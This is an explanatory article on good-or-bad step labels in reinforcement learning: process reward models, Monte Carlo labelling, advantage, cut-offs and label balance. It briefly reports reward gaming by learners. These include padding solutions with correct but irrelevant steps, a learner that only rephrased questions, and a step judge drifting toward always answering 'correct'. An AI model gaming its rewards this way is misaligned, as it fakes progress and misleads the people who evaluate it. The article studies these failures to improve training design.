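# Good-or-bad labels for intermediate steps in reinforcement learning: where to set the cut-off, and how learners game the labels

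## Step-by-step feedback in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The rating can come once, at the end of an attempt (sparse feedback), or at many points along the way (dense feedback). Designers often rate a single step as either good or bad, and this rating is called a step label. They use step labels to train language models that write out their reasoning and robots that practise physical tasks.

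*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses an algebra problem to show how labelling works. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5; what is the numerator? A language model might solve it in four steps: it calls the numerator x, which makes the denominator 3x − 7; it writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5; it multiplies out to get 5x = 6x − 14; and it correctly concludes that x = 14.

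Suppose that on another attempt the model slips in the third step, writes 5x = 6x − 7 and answers 7. A checker that looks only at the answer gives the first attempt a 1 and the second a 0, even though half of the second attempt is correct. A checker that reads every line marks the second attempt good, good, bad, bad, which shows where the mistake is. Checking only the answer can also reward faulty reasoning. If the model writes 5x = 6x + 14 and then makes a second sign error, it arrives at 14 by luck. The answer-only checker gives this attempt a 1, while the line-by-line checker still finds two bad steps.

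*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in a natural-language task, grade-school word problems. The two gave similar rates of wrong answers, but feedback on steps gave fewer reasoning errors. In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, many more human labels and harder problems. Scoring models trained on step labels were clearly better at picking out correct solutions than those trained on final-answer labels.

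### Policy, reward, return, value and advantage

The algebra problem is enough to define the five terms that recur throughout this subject. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how each term carries over from general reinforcement learning to language models.

The policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s), which is the probability of action a in state s. For a language model, the state is the problem plus everything written so far. The action is the next token (a word or a piece of one) or, if each step is treated as a single action, the next whole step. For example, if the model has written two sound steps and then writes the correct third line 75% of the time and the faulty one otherwise, π(correct line | s) = 0.75.

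A reward is the number the learner receives after an action, r_t = r(s_t, a_t). An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so the four steps of the successful attempt earn 0, 0, 0 and 1. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end, G_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T. It is 1 for the successful attempt and 0 for the one that ends in 7. Some applications shrink later rewards with a discount factor, but work on language models usually leaves it out.

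The value of a state, V(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s], is the expected return from that state if the learner keeps behaving as it does now. Suppose the model reaches 14 nine times out of ten after the correct third line, and one time out of ten after the faulty line because it occasionally corrects the error. The value of the position after step two is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the learner's average action at that point: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a. The correct third line has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2 and the faulty one 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. Both figures are specific to this model and don't follow from the algebra alone. If a model always caught its own mistakes, making one would not lower its expected return, so the faulty line would have an advantage of about zero.

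Designers don't know the 0.9 and the 0.1 in advance, so they estimate them. They either let the model finish the solution many times from the same line and count the successes (a Monte Carlo estimate), or train a second network to predict the values.

### The credit assignment problem

The simplest training rule, REINFORCE, adjusts the probability of every action in an attempt by the same factor, the return of the whole attempt. Shen and colleagues point out that this gives each step equal credit whatever it contributed. Training procedures usually subtract an average from the return, so a below-average attempt counts as negative. The update for the attempt that ended in 7 then makes all four of its steps less likely, including the two sound ones. Over enough attempts these errors average out, because sound steps appear more often in attempts that succeed, but individual updates are noisy,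 so the learner needs many of them. Working out which actions deserve the credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

The problem of judging individual steps from the final result grows with the length of the attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, gives solution lengths of about 500 tokens for easy mathematics and 30,000 or more for hard competition questions. Attempts are even longer when language models act as agents, calling tools and reading the results over many turns. In one software-engineering set-up, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent makes a wrong tool call on turn three and fails, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

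Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and now a standard way to train reasoning models, replaces the predicted value with a comparison among attempts. The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every token of a right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and every token of a wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) explain that such a group lacks either a success to imitate or a failure to move away from. They also prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the size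 of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, which is largest when the group splits evenly.

Unanimous groups are common. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on a collection of some 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. The rewards in a unanimous group contribute nothing to the update, though *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that a separate penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model can remain. One GRPO variant, DAPO, discards these groups. Step labels can still distinguish between the attempts in them. If seven of eight failed attempts set up the wrong equation and the other only slips in its last line, a checker that reads each line will not rate all eight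 equally.

However, GRPO does not assign separate credit to the steps within an attempt. Every token in an answer receives the same weight, so a solution that reaches the right answer despite two sign errors is reinforced as much as a sound one. Step labels are meant to address this problem.

### Three uses of a step label

A label can train a scoring model, it can become part of the reward, or it can go into the policy as an input.

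A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution, given the problem and the previous steps. An outcome reward model instead scores the whole solution once. PRMs are usually trained as classifiers. For each step, the PRM outputs a number r between 0 and 1, and the penalty is −log r if the step is labeled good and −log(1 − r) if it is labeled bad. For a score of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11 if the label is good and 2.30 if it is bad, so minimizing the penalty moves the scores toward the labels.

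Collecting these labels by hand is laborious. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution, counted every step from there on as incorrect, and collected 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first incorrect step in each. Once trained, a process reward model (PRM) can score steps that no person has seen. It can rank finished solutions, guide a search through partial ones, or supply rewards.

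A PRM bears most directly on credit assignment when it supplies the rewards. *DeepSeekMath* describes a step-level form of GRPO in which a PRM scores every step of every answer in the group. The scores are standardised across the group, and each token is weighted by the sum of the standardised scores from its own step to the end. Tokens early and late in the same answer can therefore receive different weights. Uesato and colleagues instead used their PRM to choose steps. They generated 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there, then trained the model to imitate the resulting solutions.

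Other schemes mix the two sources of reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) describes one that uses a PRM to find the first incorrect step, rewards the steps before it and penalises only what comes after. The survey also reports that the benefit of step rewards is less certain in reinforcement learning than in choosing among finished solutions. One cause is label gaming, in which a learner earns good labels without making the progress the labels are meant to indicate, for instance by padding a solution with correct but irrelevant steps.

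Advantage conditioning uses no reward when training the policy. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence used it in *π*0.6* to train robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. A separate network, the value function, predicts how many time steps remain until the task is done. Each time step gives a reward of −1, so the value at any point is minus the number of steps remaining, and failed attempts get a large extra penalty.

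Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take 60 more steps, the robot acts for ten steps, and the value function now predicts 45. The advantage is −10 − 45 + 60 = 5, so the robot is five steps ahead of its usual pace. If the advantage is above a set threshold, the training data for that action include the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy then learns to imitate every action in the data set, including the clumsy ones, but with each action's label attached. During deployment, operators give the robot the positive label to prompt the better kind of action.

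### Where the cut-off comes in

The cut-off, which many papers call the threshold, is the score above which a step counts as good. It turns a numerical advantage, such as the 5 in that example, into a positive or negative label. With a cut-off of 0, the robot's ten steps of folding are positive, and the policy learns to produce anything better than its average. With a cut-off of 8, the same steps are negative, and only the actions that save the most time are positive.

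Researchers still have to choose a cut-off when people label the steps. Lightman and colleagues let their labellers mark a step as neutral if it was subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor suggestion. The researchers could decide later whether to count neutral steps as good or bad. Uesato and colleagues set the cut-off in their instructions to labellers by defining what made a mistake "major".

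Much can depend on the cut-off, as the algebra problem shows. We can score each line by the share of continuations that reach 14, using the numbers above, and then apply three cut-offs.

| Line | Score | Cut-off 0 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second line, sound | 0.7 | good | good | bad |
| Third line, correct | 0.9 | good | good | good |
| Third line, faulty | 0.1 | good | bad | bad |

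With a cut-off of 0, the faulty line is labelled good because the model sometimes recovers from it, so the labels give the learner no reason to prefer the correct version. At 0.5, the faulty line is labelled bad and the correct version good. At 0.8, the second line is also labelled bad, even though it contains no error, only because the model often makes a mistake on the line after it. Training on those labels would push the learner away from a correct equation.

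## What a good or bad label is meant to measure

In the algebra example, a cut-off of 0.5 sorted the lines correctly, but only by luck. Each score was the model's chance of reaching 14, which can be low after a correct line or high after a faulty one. Designers therefore need to decide what a label should mean before they choose a cut-off.

### Correctness, value and progress

A good label can mean that the step is correct, that success is now likely, or that the step made success more likely.

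A step is correct if it is valid given the problem and the steps before it. A correct step has c_t = 1 and an incorrect one has c_t = 0, regardless of who finishes the solution. The definition is less clear for steps that come after a mistake. If the third line of the algebra problem reads 5x = 6x − 7, the next line, x = 7, follows logically from a false equation. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) therefore train their scoring model to find only the first incorrect step.

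If a right final answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the value of a step, Q_π(s, a), is the probability that policy π gets the right answer after taking step a in state s. The step gets a good label if this probability is above the cut-off.

Progress is another name for the advantage, A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s). When a language model writes a solution, the new state is always the old text plus the new step, so the value before a step equals the Q of the previous step, and the advantage is the change in the chance of success. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that step rewards should measure this change. The labels Amin and colleagues gave their robots are also of this kind.

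Ranking two steps by value can give the opposite order from ranking them by progress. Setlur and colleagues describe a search that keeps only the two most promising partial solutions. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05, say from 0.60 to 0.55. Another raises it by 0.20, say from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by value favors the harmful step because it started from a higher chance of success.

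### Four cases that separate the definitions

The table applies the three definitions to four kinds of step, with a cut-off of 0.5 for value and 0 for progress. The chances of success are illustrative.

| Step | Chance before → after | Correctness | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong line that the model nearly always repairs | 0.95 → 0.90 | bad | good | bad |
| True but useless restatement of the question | 0.70 → 0.70 | good | good | bad |
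| Sound step on a very hard problem | 0.001 → 0.002 | good | bad | good |
| Recovery move after an earlier mistake | 0.10 → 0.40 | unclear | bad | good |

The value and progress labels differ in all four cases. The wrong line still gets a good value label because the model usually corrects its own mistake, and the restatement gets one because it does no harm.

Lightman and colleagues give a real example of such a hard problem, which is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The solution they print reaches −√3 through a long series of trigonometric identities. Every step is sound, yet the model that wrote it solved the problem in only 0.1% of its attempts. Almost any cut-off on value would mark the early steps of such a solution as bad.

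The recovery move might be a line such as "let me check this against the original equation". It raises the chance of success fourfold but leaves the earlier mistake uncorrected. Uesato and colleagues would have labelled the line incorrect because it follows a major mistake, and Lightman and colleagues would not have labelled it at all. Neither set of labels encourages a learner to repair its errors.

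Correctness and value seem to carry different information. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) compared a model trained to judge correctness with one trained to predict success. The correctness model was better at detecting errors early in a solution, and the success model was better later. They also trained one network to give both scores and combined them as f = g + βh, where g scores the correctness of the steps so far, h is the predicted chance of success and β sets the balance. For each problem in a Chinese school-exam test set, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 512 solutions, and each scoring model was used to choose one. Choosing by the combined score gave a correct solution 50.4% of the time, against 47.3% for correctness alone and 46.5% for a model trained on success labels.

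### Human annotators and language-model judges

People can judge correctness directly, but they still need a definition of it. In PRM800K, the data set from Lightman and colleagues, labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. The labelling instructions defined a neutral step as appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also moved the solution forward. All other steps were negative. A positive label therefore required both correctness and progress, so a true but useless restatement was neutral.

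The main text of the same paper instead describes the neutral mark as a sign of ambiguity. But a restatement of the question is neutral under the written instructions, and it isn't ambiguous. Under those instructions, counting neutral steps as good gives something close to correctness labels, while counting them as bad gives something closer to progress labels.

Counting neutral steps as good or bad made little difference when Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose among 1,860 solutions per problem. When they multiplied the step scores together, counting neutral as good gave 78.2% correct and counting it as bad gave 77.4%. When they used only the lowest step score, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%, respectively. But this test only ranked finished solutions, and the choice could matter more for a learner that can write as many neutral steps as it likes. In the first phase of the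 project, labellers chose among alternative next steps, and the solution continued from a neutral step if no positive one was available. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress.

Human labels also contain errors. The labellers saw the final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route. Before the main phase, they had to label 30 test problems and match the researchers' own marks at least 75% of the time. The researchers also mixed test problems into the later work and removed labellers whose labelling got worse. They discarded the labels from test problems and unfinished tasks, about a quarter of the 1,085,590 they collected.

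A language model can do the same job more cheaply. Designers usually give it the problem and the solution, ask for a verdict on each step, and extract the verdicts from its reply. Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 this way for their correctness labels.

Gadetsky and colleagues replace the written verdict with a plus or minus sign inserted after each step, and record the probability that the language model assigns to that sign. Suppose the probability of a plus is 0.9 after the first step, 0.8 after the second and 0.2 after the third. The score for a first mistake in step three is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.58. The scores are 0.10 for a first mistake in step one, 0.18 for step two and 0.14 for no mistake, so the first mistake is most plausibly in step three. The method needs no human labels or known answers.

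The researchers next scored several solutions together, so that the earlier ones served as examples for the later ones, and trained a PRM on the joint scores. The PRM located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model scoring one solution at a time. However, the joint score could become very high when every solution in the batch had the same position marked as its first error, regardless of where the errors really were, so the researchers had to add a correction.

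A judge can also compare each step with a reference solution, as *SPARE* (2025) describes. Measured against hand-made labels, this method was 87.5% accurate on grade-school problems and 76.2% accurate on harder competition problems, compared with 87.3% and 76.4% for Monte Carlo estimation. The differences between the methods are too small to be meaningful with only 30 and 56 hand-labelled examples, but both methods were less accurate on the harder problems.

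### Monte Carlo estimation, step by step

Monte Carlo estimation needs no judge, only a known final answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used it to label the steps of about 440,000 solutions. To label one step, they proceeded as follows:

1. They kept the problem and the solution up to and including that step, and dropped the rest.
2. A language model, the completing model, finished the solution N times. They used N = 8.
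3. A program compared each final answer with the known one and counted the matches, M.
4. The soft label is the fraction M/N. The hard label is good if M is at least 1, and bad if M is 0.

The rule that one success makes a step good is also common in later work. Wang and colleagues justify it by defining a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer. They also chose hard labels for convenience, because a language model can learn to output one of two special tokens with its usual training.

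The rule makes hard labels depend on the number of samples. If the true chance of success after a step is p, at least one of N continuations succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The faulty line in the algebra problem, where p was 0.1, gets a good hard label 34% of the time with 4 continuations, 57% with 8 and 99.9% with 64. As N grows, the soft label M/N settles toward 0.1, but the hard label becomes more likely to be wrong.

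Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels agreed with the hand labels 86% of the time at N = 4. Agreement fell at higher N, which the researchers attributed to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to the hand labels as N grew.

On very hard problems, the opposite error occurs: sound steps get bad labels. If each continuation from a sound step has a 0.2% chance of success, all eight fail about 98% of the time, and the step then gets a bad hard label. Soft labels have the same problem, because a success fraction near zero also suggests a bad step. *SCOPE* (2025) gives this as a reason soft labels can confuse a PRM in training.

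The procedure also takes a lot of computation. A 16-step solution with 8 continuations per step needs 128 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) proposes a binary search for the first error. The search samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If any succeed, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. It then repeats this on the remaining part, so the 16-step solution needs about 32 continuations. This shortcut relies on the solution going wrong for good at a single point. If the solution goes wrong and then recovers, the search can miss both the mistake and the recovery.

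### How the completing model changes the labels

A Monte Carlo label estimates Q_π, where π is the model that completes the solution, so the same line can get different labels from different models. The faulty algebra line is labelled good under almost any cut-off if the completing model repairs it nine times out of ten, and bad if the model never rechecks it.

Early results suggested using a stronger completing model. Wang and colleagues found that larger models produced labels closer to the human ones. Labels were much worse if the completing model had not seen the test questions during training. *Athena* (2025) reports that labels from a weak completing model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, were 78.2% accurate, while those from a strong one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, were 83.4% accurate. On the steps where the two models agreed, accuracy was 94.1%. Keeping only those steps gives cleaner labels but probably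 removes many of the difficult steps.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, found no such simple benefit from size. They produced hard labels with seven completing models from the Qwen2.5 family and compared them with human labels from PRM800K. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect labels, ranged from 0.521 to 0.698. The table shows results for four of the seven models, before and after applying the researchers' filter.

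| Completing model | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy, filtered | F1, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 65.5% | 0.698 | 66.9% | 0.731 |
| Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 0.671 | 69.3% | 0.729 |
| 7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.521 | 68.2% | 0.685 |
| 32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 0.549 | 66.7% | 0.680 |

The smallest model had the highest F1, and the largest did worse than either of the mathematics models. Xie and colleagues describe two kinds of error that help explain this. Weak models produce false negatives when they fail after sound steps, while strong models produce false positives when they repair faulty ones. A more capable completing model can therefore reduce false negatives but add false positives. The earlier studies may have found mostly the benefit because they used different problems and, in *Math-Shepherd*'s case, older models.

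The filter targets false positives by having a second language model check whether a later line in each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step under review. If one does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. Suppose two of eight continuations from the faulty algebra line reach 14, both by fixing that line. The plain rule would label the line good, while the filtered rule would label it bad. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the filter improved accuracy and F1 for all seven models that wrote the continuations.

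False negatives are harder to find, because a failed continuation contains no sign that the earlier step was sound. To correct them, Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the filtered labels and compare its scores with those labels. Where the two differ by more than a margin, the score replaces the label, so a step labeled 0 but scored 0.8 is relabeled 0.8. They then retrain the PRM and repeat, narrowing the margin from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1.

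They tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which the first error is marked. The F1 score, which balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on flawless ones, was 30.4 out of 100 with plain Monte Carlo labels, 44.3 with the filter, and 57.4 with the filter and the revisions. A PRM from the Qwen team, trained on about twelve times as many solutions with its own label filtering, reached 73.5.

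The benefit was smaller when the PRMs were used to choose among eight finished solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% with plain labels to 75.9% with the full method, while a majority vote among the eight answers scored 75.8%. The researchers did not test the PRMs as rewards in reinforcement learning.

All these comparisons use the correctness of a step as the ground truth. By that standard, a high Monte Carlo score for a wrong step that the model will later fix is an error, but the score is still an accurate estimate of the model's chance of success.

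### Rewarding progress under a separate prover

Setlur and colleagues accept that step scores depend on a policy and ask which policy makes them most useful. They call the learner the base policy, π, and measure progress under a second policy, the prover μ. Each step is reinforced in proportion to Q_π(s, a) + α A_μ(s, a). The first term is the usual credit for the final result, the second is the step's progress under the prover, and α sets the weight of that progress.

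The learner's own progress would add nothing. If μ = π, the sum becomes (1 + α) Q_π(s, a) − α V_π(s). V_π(s) is the same for every step the learner could take from that state, so it doesn't affect the average update, which is just the ordinary outcome-based update multiplied by 1 + α. A weak learner's own progress is also close to zero on most steps, because it fails from nearly every state.

A very strong prover is no better, because it succeeds after nearly any step and so also shows almost no progress on each one. Rewarding the strong prover's value instead of its progress is worse, because merely restating the question then earns a high score. When Setlur and colleagues tried this, the learner ended up only rephrasing questions.

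Useful provers are neither too weak nor too strong to distinguish between steps. One way to build such a prover is best-of-K, in which the base policy makes K attempts and a checker keeps the best. If the base policy's chance of success after a step is Q, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − Q)^K. If the base policy succeeds 5% of the time after one candidate step and 15% after another, the gap is 10 percentage points. With K = 4, the chances are 19% and 48%, a gap of 29 points. With K = 32 they are 81% and 99%, and with K = 128 both are above 99%, so the prover's success rate no longer distinguishes the two steps.

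The experiments fit this pattern. The researchers trained Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition mathematics. In a search over partial solutions with the smallest model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the larger model itself. In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7% over rewards from an outcome model alone, for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter learners.

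However, a step that is progress for one policy may not be progress for another. Suppose a step introduces a clever substitution. The prover can use it well, so its chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.8, but the learner can't, and its chance falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The prover's label for the step is good, even though the step currently hurts the learner.

Setlur and colleagues account for this objection in their theory. They prove a lower bound on how much the learner improves in one small update, and the bound depends on two quantities. The first is the variance of A_μ across the steps the learner might write, which is large if the prover separates good steps from bad ones. The second is the average of A_μ × A_π, which is negative if A_μ and A_π tend to have opposite signs. In the substitution example, the product is 0.5 × (−0.15) = −0.075. A prover can help despite some disagreement of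 this kind if it separates the steps well enough.

Researchers can use the theorem to check a given prover against a given learner, but it doesn't give them a way to design provers for a learner that keeps changing. In the experiments, the provers stayed fixed and the learners surpassed them within a few updates. The gains continued anyway, which suggests a prover can remain useful for some time after the learner surpasses it.

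Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a more general result in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* If the step rewards are any prover's advantages, the policy that earns the most reward is also the best at the real task. When only the final answer is rewarded, this follows from how the step rewards add up. If the prover's chance of success starts at 0.3, it ends at 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, so the step rewards total +0.7 or −0.3, whatever happened in between. A different prover changes the starting chance and how the total is spread over the steps, but the policy with the highest expected total is still the one that succeeds most often. Jia and colleagues also show that this guarantee does not hold for Q-values.

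This result concerns the total over an attempt. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, so a step rated harmful under the prover can count against the learner even if it helps later. The proof also relies on exact advantages. Once a cut-off turns them into labels, a gain of 0.01 and a gain of 0.5 both become "good", and the labels no longer add up to the final outcome.

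## Balance, information and error in two-valued labels

A two-valued label records only which side of the cut-off a step's score fell on. If nearly every step falls on the same side, the labels hardly distinguish one step from another, so many designers aim for an even split between good and bad. But moving the cut-off to get this split can make correct labels wrong.

### Why designers want balanced labels

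A scoring model trained mostly on good steps can do well by calling every step good. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, met this problem when training a language model to judge the steps of mathematical solutions. The judge writes an analysis of a step and then a verdict, and it receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the step's Monte Carlo label. When one success was enough for a good label, 70.2% of the labels for one model's solutions were good. A judge that always answered "correct" would average a reward of 0.702, and in early runs the judge drifted toward always giving that answer. Such drift can also stall learning, because the researchers used GRPO, in which a group of identical verdicts contributes nothing to the update.

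The researchers discarded examples labelled "good" until the two classes were the same size. Without this balancing, the judge's score on ProcessBench fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

Weighting the examples has a similar effect and discards nothing. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), 26% of the reasoning steps in the training set contained an error. The researchers multiplied the training penalty on those steps by 3, so that the two classes counted about equally. Both methods leave the labels unchanged, whereas moving the cut-off balances the classes by relabelling some steps.

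Discarding examples of the common class to balance a training set loses useful information when the other class is very rare. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compared balanced and unbalanced training sets for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. It measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With 1 to 10 positive examples, keeping many negatives raised AUC by 0.045 on a set of spam emails and by 0.055 on MASK, a test of honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. A designer with only a handful of bad steps faces the same choice about whether to discard good ones, though these probes did not score reasoning steps.

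### How much information a label carries

Binary entropy measures the information in a two-valued label. If a share s of the labels are bad, the average label carries

H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. An even split gives H(0.5) = 1. If only 3.57% of labels are bad, as in a large data set discussed below, the average is about 0.22 bits. Most of that comes from the rare class: each bad label carries log₂(1/0.0357) = 4.8 bits, and each good one about 0.05.

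Labelling errors reduce these figures. Suppose half the steps are bad and a random 20% of the labels are flipped. Each label then carries 1 − H(0.2) = 0.28 bits about the true class, slightly more than a clean label with 3.57% negatives. More generally, if labels flip at a rate ε in both directions, the information is H(s′) − H(ε), where s′ is the share of bad labels after the flips.

| Truly bad steps | Labels flipped | Bits per label |
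|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 1.00 |
| 29.8% | none | 0.88 |
| 3.57% | none | 0.22 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.28 |
| 3.57% | 20% | 0.04 |

The second row has the same split as the *StepWiser* labels, which already carried close to the maximum information before the researchers balanced them. Their judge struggled because guessing the more common label was rewarded, not because the labels carried too little information. The last two rows show that balance still helps at a given error rate, but not if achieving it adds too many errors. An evenly split label with more than about 23% of its values flipped carries less information than an error-free label with 3.57% negatives.

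Entropy also doesn't depend on what the label is about. A designer could label a step good if it contains an even number of characters. The labels would be nearly balanced and carry about one bit each, but none of that information would be about the mathematics.

### Errors near the cut-off

Sampling errors mostly affect steps whose scores are close to the cut-off. Suppose a designer samples 16 continuations from each step and calls the step good if more than half succeed. A step with a true success rate of 0.9 gets a good label more than 99.9% of the time, but a step with a true rate of 0.55 gets one only 56% of the time.

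With a cut-off of 0, a step gets a good label if any of its 16 continuations succeeds, so the step at 0.55 almost certainly gets one. Labels are now uncertain for steps with success rates near zero. A step with a true success rate of 0.05, for example, gets a good label 56% of the time.

The number of wrong labels therefore depends on how many steps lie near each cut-off. For example, 1,000 steps might include 50 with a success rate of about 0.05 and 200 with a rate of about 0.55. About 22 of the first group would get a bad label by chance with a cut-off of 0, compared with about 87 of the second group with a cut-off of 0.5. If the distribution of scores has a single peak, a cut-off that splits the steps evenly falls near that peak, where the steps are most concentrated.

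Scores cluster at the two ends, rather than forming a hump, when nearly every step leads to either almost certain success or almost certain failure. Few steps then lie in the middle, so a cut-off there is the safest choice. A step with a 2% success rate would almost never be labelled good with a cut-off of 0.5, but it would be labelled good 28% of the time with a cut-off of 0. Designers need to look at the distribution of scores to see whether it has a hump or two clusters.

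### Setting the cut-off from the costs of mistakes

A designer can instead choose the cut-off by asking how much each kind of mistake matters. Let q be the probability that a step is good, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative, with no cost for a correct label. Labelling the step good has an expected cost of (1 − q)c_FP, and labelling it bad has an expected cost of q c_FN. The good label is cheaper when

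(1 − q)c_FP < q c_FN.

Adding q c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < q(c_FP + c_FN), so the designer should label the step good when

q > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If false positives and false negatives cost the same, the cut-off is 0.5. If a false positive costs four times as much, the cut-off is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. His example of a decision against the more likely answer is a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

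The share of good steps affects q, since a step is more likely to be good if most steps are. But the share does not appear in the rule itself, and it gives no reason to want equal numbers of good and bad labels.

Elkan also showed that if a classifier uses a cut-off of 0.5, multiplying the number of bad examples in its training set by t/(1 − t) makes it behave as if the cut-off were t. *StepWiser*'s balancing multiplied the weight of bad steps relative to good ones by 70.2/29.8, or about 2.4, which corresponds to a cut-off of 0.70. Fully balancing a set with 3.57% bad steps would multiply their relative weight by 27, which corresponds to a cut-off of 0.96. A designer who does this treats a false positive as 27 times as bad as a false negative, perhaps unintentionally.

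Elkan argued that rebalancing had little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree classifiers of the time. He advised training on the data as given and applying the cost rule to the resulting probabilities. That advice suits a PRM, which outputs a probability for each step. It suits the *StepWiser* judge less well, because the judge is rewarded only for its final verdict and not for reporting a probability to which a designer could later apply a cut-off.

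The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that scores that only rank cases in the right order are not enough. Suppose only 60% of the steps that a PRM scores at 0.85 are actually good. If a false positive counts as a loss of 4 and a false negative as a loss of 1, the rule would label these steps good, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 each. Labelling them bad would reduce the expected loss to 0.6. If the probabilities are unreliable, a designer can use the method in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), which calculates the total loss for each possible cut-off on a set of labelled examples and selects the cut-off with the lowest total.

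A Monte Carlo score measures one model's chance of success, so it can't replace q when the designer wants to know whether a step is correct. Applying the 0.8 cut-off to that score would label sound steps on very hard problems bad because the model rarely solves those problems, which has nothing to do with the harm done by mislabelling.

### A cautious cut-off for imagined robot attempts

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a cut-off of 0.8 to label whole robot attempts. They trained a robot arm on tasks such as stacking blocks, scooping peanuts and drawing a circle. Real attempts are slow to collect, so they also used a world model, which generates video of what would happen if the robot took certain actions. In each round, the robot made 50 real attempts per task and the world model produced 500 imagined ones.

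Guo and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge from a 16-frame video of each imagined attempt whether the robot had completed the task. The model's direct answers were too optimistic, so they accepted an attempt only if the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared both methods with human labels on 40 attempts.

| True outcome and label | Direct yes or no | "Yes" above 0.8 |
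|---|---|---|
| Success, labelled success | 15 | 10 |
| Success, labelled failure | 7 | 12 |
| Failure, labelled success | 8 | 2 |
| Failure, labelled failure | 10 | 16 |

Raising the cut-off barely changed the total number of mistakes, from 15 to 14, but false positives fell from 8 to 2 while false negatives rose from 7 to 12. If each false positive counts as four mistakes and each false negative as one, the total falls from 39 to 20. The higher cut-off gives a lower weighted total as long as a false positive counts more than five-sixths as much as a false negative.

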